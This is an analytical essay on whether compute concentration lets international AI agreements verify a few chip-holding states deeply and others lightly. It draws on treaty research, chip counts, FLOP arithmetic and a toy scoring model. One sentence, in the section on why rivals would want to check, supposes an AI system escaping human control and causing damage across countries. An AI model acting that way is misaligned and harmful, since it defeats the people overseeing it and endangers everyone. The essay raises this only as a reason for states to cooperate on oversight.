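# Compute concentration and the tradeoff between deep and broad AI agreements

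## What an AI agreement would check, and why attention falls on chips

Proposed international agreements on advanced AI would have states jointly limit or supervise how companies and governments build the most capable AI systems. The depth of an agreement is how much it demands of its members, which in AI mostly means how closely they let one another inspect their activities. Its breadth is how many states take part. According to a long-standing view in political science, depth tends to come at the expense of breadth, so treaty-makers have to choose between strict terms and a large membership. Some writers think AI may partly escape this choice because advanced AI depends on computing capacity ("compute"), most of which they say is held by a small number of states. The question is whether verification can be deep among those states and light elsewhere.

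### What states might agree to

The simplest proposal is a pause, in which developers stop improving their best models for a time. In June 2026, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

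A rule could also let developers keep training but restrict how they divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of it to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. It also suggests that companies might have to wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it to automate AI research. The proposals are for US law, but Lifland and colleagues think they are promising for an international regime too.

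Licensing, by contrast, controls access to the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines how it might work. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notification before granting access. Governments could then allow only certified developers from participating countries to have large-scale access, which would give other countries a commercial reason to join.

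*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully drafted proposal, and it would cap the size of AI training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above one size and monitor it above a smaller one, measuring size by the number of arithmetic operations.

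### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers find good values for the weights by passing huge amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights. This whole process is called a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but all the answers together usually take more.

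The size of a training run matters because bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Measured performance improves smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. But FLOP is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a less direct one for how dangerous it is, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

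The operations run on AI chips, specialised processors that perform many calculations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, industrial buildings as large as several football fields, with their own cooling, power supply and fast networks between the chips. Machines print the chips' circuits onto silicon in separate factories, called fabs, which may be on another continent. The chips' users may be elsewhere too, because most AI developers rent computing time over the internet. A state can therefore make chips without hosting many, or host many without developing much AI.

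Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable working assumption. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. One H100 therefore delivers

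10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP, finished in that time, needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

Doubling the assumed time would halve the number of chips, while assuming 30% utilisation would raise it to about 39,000. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 29,000 would have cost around $900 million. They would draw about 37 megawatts at the rated power of Nvidia's eight-chip system, excluding cooling and networking.

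| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Why the size matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | Monitoring would begin here under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | The same draft bans anything larger |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,160 | Estimated size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | US companies had to report larger runs under a 2023 executive order, since revoked |

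Only a rich company or a determined government can assemble the 29,000 H100s in the table, but 290 would have cost about $9 million in 2025, which many organisations in many countries could afford. The number of states that could break an agreement therefore depends heavily on its threshold. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. To enforce it, they would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. On the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24.

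### Why rivals would want to check

Slowing down is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if everyone held back, but each fears being the only one to do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because holding back alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage. It might also gain little safety, since an AI system that escapes human control in one country can do damage in all of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly backs a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

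Verification is meant to remove the need for trust. Baker and colleagues divide it into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is and follows the rules. They also have to confirm that the state is not doing any undeclared computing, whether on chips they already know about or in a data centre they have never seen. The second task is harder to finish, because no number of clean inspections can prove that there is no hidden site.

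Some of the methods are low-tech. MIRI's *Summary* of its technical work on verification describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could require activity logs and re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. Large training runs can also be detected from outside the chips, by metering the network or the power supply, because thousands of chips working on one model must exchange data at high speed. Baker and colleagues add security features built into the chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage.

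A deep agreement that used all of these methods would require a state to let a rival's inspectors, or devices the rival had vetted, into buildings where its companies keep their most valuable secrets and its military may be doing some of its work. The technology to do this without leaking those secrets is unfinished. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The UN board's brief reported wide disagreement among its experts about checks built into hardware. Optimists thought two years and tens of millions of dollars would bring these checks to production at scale, while pessimists thought that was impossible. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) still described the available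 mechanisms as unevenly mature and in need of testing.

### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and an agreement could in principle try to control any of them. Sastry and colleagues compare the four inputs by how easily each can be detected, denied to others and quantified, and by how concentrated its supply is. They rate compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any.

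Compute is detectable because it takes up a lot of space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and a large data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. Datasets and training methods are harder to detect because they fit on a disk. But a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and most large data centres house ordinary computers, so an image of the roof reveals little about the work inside. This is one reason MIRI recommends that inspectors primarily track chips rather than buildings.

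Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. The holder can disconnect an unwelcome user, and while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Information is harder to control. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the researcher cannot take it back. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The weights of a finished model are also information. Theft or an open release can spread them to computers all over the world, and running a copy takes only a modest number of chips. That is the main reason to apply controls before and during training, when the developer still needs a great deal of hardware in one system.

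Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, look up how many operations per second each performs, and calculate the largest run a site could complete in a given time, much as in the conversion above. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for talent, and a scientist's citation count is a poor guide to what they will invent next year.

Concentration is the only one of the four properties that concerns geography. Chips can be counted, and their owners can cut off a user's access, as easily in Nairobi as in Texas. If chips were spread evenly over 190 countries, the other three properties would still make verification technically possible, but it would need inspectors and consent in all 190. The UN board concludes that because the capability is concentrated, a verification system would need the agreement of fewer players.

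However, some of the evidence for concentration supports that conclusion better than the rest. The board points out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. These facts show that a few governments could restrict the supply of new chips, but they do not show where the existing chips are. A government that can block a sale still cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre unless the host lets them in. An agreement that relied on concentration would probably need both control over the supply of chips and possession of the chips themselves.

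People who agree on where to start disagree about how far the agreement must eventually reach. In remarks that Zvi collected, Dean Ball, who works on long-range strategy at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thinks an agreement would need only the United States and China to begin with, along with the countries their commitment would sway. Scher and colleagues would also begin with those two, but they hold that a halt has to extend to all countries. Without global enforcement, they argue, an agreement between the two would give way to the next closest developer, likely in a couple of years.

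## Why strict agreements are thought to attract fewer members

A government that dislikes a treaty's terms can refuse to sign. Negotiators can soften the terms to win it over, but if they soften them for everybody, the treaty becomes shallower as it becomes broader. Complaints about the results are common, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists a "crisis of effectiveness" in global forums among the long-standing problems of international institutions. Research on treaties provides some support for the tradeoff between depth and breadth, but it also suggests that much of the problem comes from giving every member the same terms.

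### How reluctant members weaken a treaty

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans something no government intended to do is shallow, even if its wording is strict.

Some scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties even with little enforcement, and concluded that helping states comply matters more than punishing them. Downs and colleagues reply that governments may mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

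Deeper treaties are harder to keep because they make cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so it takes a longer punishment to deter cheating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assume.

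Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, summarise the usual argument that a treaty with many members is hard to enforce unless its terms are mild enough for the most reluctant states. Under stricter terms, those states would free-ride, benefiting from everyone else's restraint without restraining themselves.

The standard example is the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect the sea from pollution. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes Downs and colleagues as saying that the plan won everyone's consent by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping and leaving out enforcement. Pollution then increased, and fishing crews widely ignored a European ban on very long drift nets. The case shows that a broad agreement can be almost worthless, but it doesn't show that a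 narrower treaty would have protected the sea. If only half the coastal countries had signed strict limits, the others could have kept dumping.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, propose easing the problem by starting with the most willing states and admitting the others in stages. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives a simplified version of their reasoning. Suppose eleven states could join an agreement whose members set a single pollution limit for all of them by majority vote. State 1 wants the lowest limit, state 2 the next lowest, and so on. The middle voter's preferred limit wins. If all eleven states join, the middle voter is state 6. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, and the limit is much stricter.

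The small treaty leaves six states free to pollute as they like, so the water may not end up cleaner. But the founders can set strict terms first and admit each other state once it is willing to accept terms close to those. Downs and colleagues argue that admitting states in this order can greatly reduce the tradeoff, and they test the claim on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

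### When members may accept different terms

Gilligan objects that the eleven states face a tradeoff only because they must all adopt the same limit. Suppose states 1 and 2 are willing to cut their pollution sharply and state 3 is not. Loosening the limit for states 1 and 2 will not win over state 3, which wants to keep polluting but has no wish for its neighbours to pollute too. The three could instead sign a treaty with low limits for states 1 and 2 and a higher one for state 3, and all would be better off than with no treaty.

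To show that this holds more generally, Gilligan builds a model in which each state i chooses a level of pollution x_i. It has a preferred level for itself, z_i, and would like every other state to emit nothing. Its payoff is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − (the sum of x_j² over all other states j).

The first term is a state's loss from departing from its preferred level, and the second is the harm from everyone else's pollution. Without a treaty, each state emits z_i, and all of them suffer more than they need to.

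The states then bargain. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Members punish any cheating by returning to their old levels for a fixed number of periods. The proposer therefore has to offer each state enough to make it sign and keep it from cheating, but has no reason to offer more.

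Suppose the proposer has worked out the best treaty for a small group and considers adding one more state. Even if the newcomer cuts its pollution only slightly, the existing members gain, so they now benefit more than is needed to keep them in the treaty. The proposer can use this surplus to ask them for further cuts. Each cut benefits all the other members, which creates more surplus and allows more cuts. Gilligan proves that adding a member never raises the pollution limit of any state other than the proposer. The proposer may take part of the gain by polluting somewhat more, but not enough to cancel the others' cuts.

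Gilligan gives an example with five states, in which state 5 prefers to pollute twice as much as the others:

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, the proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The broader treaty is also the deeper one. States 2, 3 and 4 cut their pollution by 89% when state 5 is a member and by only 67% when it is not. (The limits do not quite fit Gilligan's own formulas, which would put them about a third lower, but the formulas produce the same pattern.)

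The result does not cover agreements in which members' policies have to be identical. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, for example, and members of a customs union charge the same tariffs to outsiders. Gilligan accepts that the tradeoff is real in these cases, and cites the debate over which countries should join Europe's monetary union first. The tradeoff may also be real where the whole purpose of an agreement is to settle on one common standard.

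A more serious limitation, which Gilligan acknowledges, is that the model rules out free-riding. State 5 would be better off outside the treaty, with a payoff of −0.55, than inside it, with −0.74. It joins only because the model requires unanimity, so its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for another round. Real treaties usually take effect without some of the states that matter, and those states can then benefit from the treaty without accepting its obligations. The model therefore shows that reluctant members need not dilute a treaty, but not how to get them to join.

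One way to attract reluctant states to a strict agreement is to pay them, but this is expensive if every state gets the same terms. Thompson and Verdier note that a uniform offer must satisfy the state with the highest cost of complying, so the others receive more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this waste but require much more negotiation, since 100 countries form 4,950 pairs. Thompson and Verdier therefore expect many regimes to combine a fairly shallow general treaty with special deals for the states hardest to persuade, and to leave out those that would cost too much. They cite nuclear non-proliferation, where one treaty covers many states and the United States gives some of them separate security guarantees.

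### What the record of treaties shows

Bernauer and colleagues tested the tradeoff on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to all countries. They recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets or monitoring, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than those without, as the theory predicts. Treaties with monitoring had about 6% more, as did treaties with enforcement, but neither difference was statistically significant. Treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications. Those that offered financial or technical help to all members had 79% more, and those that reserved it for developing countries had more than seven times as many. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that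 depth has several dimensions, and that only some of them discourage countries from joining.

The finding on monitoring is the most relevant to AI, but it is weak evidence. The margin of error runs from 22% fewer ratifications to 43% more. The study also records whether a treaty has monitoring but not how intrusive it is. It counts the 1992 UN climate convention as having monitoring, although its main duties are to report and submit to review. Bernauer and colleagues admit that most of the monitoring in their sample may exist mainly on paper, in which case governments would have little reason to fear it.

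The sample also has a selection problem, because it contains only treaties that negotiators managed to finish, and they may have removed whatever would have driven countries away. Bernauer and colleagues think their results probably understate how much specific targets deter countries from joining, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do. The results may overstate the effect of aid, because negotiators are most likely to offer it when they need developing countries to join.

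Trade provides evidence on what happens as an agreement gains members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) measure depth by how much more two countries traded when both were members. They use about 680,000 yearly records of one country's imports from another between 1948 and 2012. They adjust for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for anything that affected all of one country's imports or exports in a given year.

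When the GATT had ten members, membership was associated with about 20% more trade between any two of them. The effect shrank as more countries joined, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at about 60 members, which the GATT reached around 1964. The WTO began with 98 members and an effect of nearly 50%, which had also faded by 2005, when it had about 148 members. The evidence for this pattern is stronger for the WTO. When Bearce and colleagues applied a stricter method to more than a million records, they found no clear benefit from the GATT at any size, but the WTO's effect still declined.

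This is consistent with Gilligan, who was writing about the terms on which states set up a treaty. Bearce and colleagues accept that the GATT was probably both the broadest and the deepest trade agreement when it began. They blame its later decline on deciding by consensus. Each new member gained the power to block new rules, and under the GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it.

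The number of members is only part of the explanation. The United States has also used the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus to block new judges for its appeals body, which had only one left by December 2019, and it would have had the same veto in a much smaller organisation. Goldstein and Sykes, both of Stanford University, also blame the loss of American support for the WTO on rigid rules, including the requirement that members accept its agreements as a single package. They describe the original GATT as more flexible. An agreement might therefore safely admit many members if it does not give each one a veto over the others' obligations.

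### Demanding much and checking little

Most of this research concerns how much a treaty requires states to change what they do, rather than how closely the parties check one another. A treaty can be deep in one respect and shallow in the other. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s set ambitious limits on warships but did little to check compliance, and Japan's battleship Yamato turned out to be 95% heavier than announced. Conversely, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer that trains only mid-sized models might have to admit inspectors without giving up any of its plans.

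The two kinds of depth are connected, because states cannot punish cheating that they do not detect. Suppose that cheating brings a gain G, that inspectors catch it with probability q, and that a state they catch then loses L. Cheating does not pay as long as

q × L > G.

If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the punishment has to be twice as severe as it would if they caught them all. Downs and colleagues showed that the gain from cheating (G) rises as commitments deepen. When the parties cannot make the punishment (L) much larger, as is likely between nuclear-armed rivals, they have to raise the chance of detection (q) through more intrusive inspection. The same applies directly to AI, where an agreement that bans something very valuable needs intrusive inspection even if its text is only a page long.

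Gilligan's result carries over less directly because members in the model always know when one of them has cheated, so they need no inspectors. But the reasoning would still apply if x_i stood for how much of its computing a state keeps hidden, because each state would like to keep its own secrets and see everyone else's. Admitting a secretive state on lighter terms would then give the others no reason to open up less to one another. For example, a country with one small data centre could accept an occasional inspection while the United States and China accepted permanent monitoring.

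The analogy fails where checks have to be the same for everyone. Two rivals will probably each insist on as much access as they grant. The search for hidden sites also has to extend beyond the states with the most chips, because any exempt member would be an obvious place for a cheater to build. Even the lightest terms would therefore have to include some minimum access.

The evidence from trade has little to do with inspection, because tariffs are public and customs offices count the goods. This also helps explain why trade agreements can stay fairly shallow. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) shows that a deal that limits tariffs but leaves domestic policy to each country can remain efficient even between rival great powers. That approach is less suited to an AI agreement, because the activity it restricts takes place inside data centres, where it is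 harder to observe.

Unequal obligations are still the best-known way to ease the tradeoff. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, set emission targets only for a listed group of countries. The argument from compute concentration applies the same idea to verification, with the advantage that a single rule for every country could produce much of the inequality in obligations. A ban on very large training runs would barely constrain a country that plans none, and a country with few data centres would have few to open to inspectors.

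But an AI agreement would ask the most of the states with the most compute, which may feel they have the least to fear from an unrestricted race. In Gilligan's example, by contrast, the biggest polluter gets the mildest terms, cutting its emissions by only a third, because it suffers least if there is no treaty. Downs and colleagues also propose starting a treaty with the most willing states, and the largest holders of compute may not be among them. Those holders would have more reason to accept an agreement if they believed that their own training runs, and not only their rivals', put them in danger.

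## The argument from concentration, premise by premise

A treaty that sets different terms for different members can be strict with a few states and lenient with the rest. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI industry suits this approach. The companies that dominate advanced AI chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so Belfield infers that an agreement to control the chips "only needs the active participation of a small group". Other writers reach a similar conclusion by counting the states that hold the chips instead of those that make them.

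The general argument is that a few states could control dangerous AI development by verifying one another closely, while other states accept light obligations or go without chips. It depends on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| | Premise | It fails if | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developing dangerous AI takes a very large amount of compute | A small cluster is enough | Whether better algorithms will put dangerous training within reach of more states |
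| 2 | A few states hold most of that compute and the means to make more | Large stocks of chips or important factories lie elsewhere | How concentrated AI compute is, layer by layer |
| 3 | Those states can accept deep verification of one another | One of them refuses inspection, or opens only unimportant sites | Whether the few states that matter would accept deep verification of each other; Earlier agreements among the few holders of a technology |
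| 4 | Light duties or a denial of chips are enough for all other states | One of them buys, smuggles or makes enough chips for a dangerous project | What states outside the deep regime can do; Earlier agreements among the few holders of a technology |
| 5 | The first four premises stay true for long enough to matter | Dangerous training becomes cheap, or chips spread, before the agreement has done its work | Whether better algorithms will put dangerous training within reach of more states; Whether chips, models and training methods are spreading |

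### How the premises depend on one another

Premise 1 is the reason to count chips at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's first reason for basing verification on compute is that training frontier AI takes huge computing resources. But developers may use far more compute in the leading training runs than a dangerous model requires. A company trying to beat its competitors will spend as much as it can afford, even if a weaker model could already do serious harm. Belfield accepts that the case for governing AI through compute would be much weaker if larger runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers got better at spreading a run over many sites.

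The "few states" in premise 2 could be the suppliers on Belfield's list or the United States and China, which other proposals start with because they lead in AI development. Only the United States belongs to both groups. The suppliers have no right to inspect chips they have already sold, and the United States and China would need the suppliers' help to track new ones.

Either group can also change. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but calls this lead fragile. Limited grid capacity, permitting and political opposition are slowing projects there, while the Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers.

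Small holders may also join forces. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling the compute they have, plan to build or could readily obtain, though they would need much more investment to keep up with the leaders after that. If they succeeded, states that each seemed too small to matter would together become a major holder.

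Premise 4 is easier to believe when the threshold for dangerous AI is high. A treaty that covers only runs of 10^26 FLOP can leave out most countries. Extending it to runs of 10^24 FLOP requires including many more, even if the distribution of chips stays the same.

How long the concentration has to last depends on what the agreement is for. Belfield wants permanent institutions, which may take years or decades to build. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. A plan to slow development and finish the necessary safety research in ten years needs only a weaker version of premise 5, because the concentration would not have to last as long. In each case, chips and methods can spread during the years spent negotiating and training inspectors.

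### Whom three proposals would inspect

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement copies the structure of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied. Each state would regulate its own developers, with extra scrutiny for the largest training runs. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for such scrutiny and expects the figure to rise.

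The biggest data centres in the participating states would face the closest checks. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies, and that a registry of chips could start with reports from six: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might only open randomly chosen racks and check that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring. A state with no large AI data centres would have little to do, because the chips in question make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

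Belfield expects China to stay out, at least at first. Its relations with the United States are hostile, it objects to the existing export controls, and the United States and its allies worry about espionage. The agreement would therefore leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected and rely on denying it chips. Belfield argues this can work because AI chips are hard to stockpile. New generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country that cannot keep buying falls behind.

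Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which makes Belfield's 2024 judgment that smuggling was relatively small hard to maintain. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 23 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold Belfield mentions. The chips are probably not all in one place, and the controls may still have slowed China down. But the controls have not kept China below the threshold, so a treaty that excludes China cannot rely only on denying it compute.

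Scher and colleagues instead make China a central party to their agreement. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, and allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, but the number of parties that must approve a rule change would be limited so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

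These rules would mainly burden the United States and China, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to many monitored chips. A country with few chips would still have heavier duties than under Belfield's agreement, because it would also have to help find unreported chips and stop its scientists from doing research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

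To make the halt global, MIRI expects the United States and China to bring in almost all other states, using inducements such as access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions if necessary. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of an earlier MIRI draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only parties to the agreement buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment. MIRI is more cautious about the equipment, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. In MIRI's view, concentration makes an agreement easier to start, but the agreement still needs broad membership.

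The third proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The same forecasting group produced the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Plan A is also a scenario, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two states would verify the deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and use sales records and intelligence to find existing ones. They would then move almost all chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's facilities. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The states would set a ceiling on AI capability, rather than a fixed limit in FLOP,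 and raise it together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts.

Plan A demands unusual openness from the two main parties. Data centres used for frontier research would have to publish their model designs and training methods, while those that serve customers could keep their work private, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of their interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

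Accounts of the plan differ on how much it needs other countries. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers with little real voting power, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. On this account, their participation "isn't strictly necessary" because no other country could do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox report that the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

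The plan's own details support the broader version, because they show that an agreement led by two states can still depend on the consent of several others. Joint control of new chips requires Taiwan's cooperation, because TSMC makes most of them there. Kokotajlo also suggests that the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, either rival could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to this, and would probably want more than observer status in return.

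Even with inspection, the two leading states would need a way to make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no procedure for deciding anything. The United States and China might each know exactly what the other is training and still disagree about when to raise the ceiling. Having only two decision-makers avoids the problem that slowed the World Trade Organization, where well over a hundred members could each block a new rule. But if both states must agree to every increase, either can still block it, and the agreement has to specify what happens then.

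### A toy case

An example shows how much concentration can help and when it stops helping. Suppose ten states hold all the world's AI compute. State A has 72%, state B has 10%, and the other eight have 2.25% each. A's share is close to the American share of computing clusters that Carnegie reports, but the other figures are invented.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods a state can use on its own, methods that need access for inspectors, and methods that need special arrangements for the hardware. The example here uses a scale of inspection depth from level 0 to level 6. At level 1, a state declares its data centres and the other states check what they can from outside, using satellites and intelligence. Level 2 adds occasional visits. Level 6 means permanent inspectors and monitoring equipment attached to the chips.

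A treaty's score is the sum, over all members, of

share of compute × level of inspection.

A perfect treaty would score 6. The last column of the table shows what the same treaty would score if each of the ten states held 10% of the compute.

| Treaty | Score with A at 72% and B at 10% | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at level 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A and B at level 6, no other members | 4.9 | 1.2 |
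| A and B at level 6, the others at level 2 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| All ten at level 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The other eight at level 6, without A and B | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| A and B at level 1, the others at level 6 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

If A and B are willing to accept level 6, concentration helps a great deal. A treaty between the two of them scores 4.9, more than twice the score of a treaty that includes everyone at level 2. With equal shares, the same two-state treaty would score only 1.2. Admitting the other eight on light terms raises the score modestly, from 4.9 to 5.3, without making A and B's commitments any shallower.

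Suppose instead that A and B will accept only level 1, while the other eight states would accept level 6. If all members must have the same terms, negotiators can either include everyone at level 1 or leave out A and B, and the score is about 1 either way. Giving A and B separate terms raises it to 1.9. If all ten states held equal shares of compute, the eight willing states could reach 4.8 without A and B. Concentration therefore makes a good treaty impossible in this case, although it helped when the largest holders were willing.

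A's position is especially strong, because without A the score cannot exceed 1.7, even if all nine other states accept level 6. B also has much more influence over the treaty than its 10% of compute suggests. A treaty of the other nine could still score 5.4 without B, but A may be unwilling to open its data centres to inspectors while its main rival stays closed. If B's refusal keeps A out too, the best possible score falls to 1.1.

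The eight small states together hold 18%, almost twice as much as B. If they pooled their compute, as *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* proposes for mid-sized economies, a treaty between A and B would still score 4.9 even though it left the world's second-largest AI project uninspected.

### Why a high score does not mean safety

A single violator may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it may not need a large share of the world's chips. The score does not reflect this because it treats every chip as adding the same small amount of danger. If the ten states had 10 million H100-equivalents in total, each of the small ones would have 225,000, enough for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. A run just above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.003% of the total. Even a treaty that put 99.9% of all chips under perfect inspection would leave 10,000 outside, enough for 34 such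 runs at once.

The number of states can also matter more than their shares. Suppose that A and B cannot cheat, but that each of the other eight has a 3% chance of completing a dangerous project in secret while the treaty lasts. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97^8 ≈ 22%.

This calculation does not include the states' shares of compute, which matter only because a state with too few chips could not attempt the project. A country with no AI chips adds nothing to a treaty's score when it joins, but it could be a good place for another state to hide chips.

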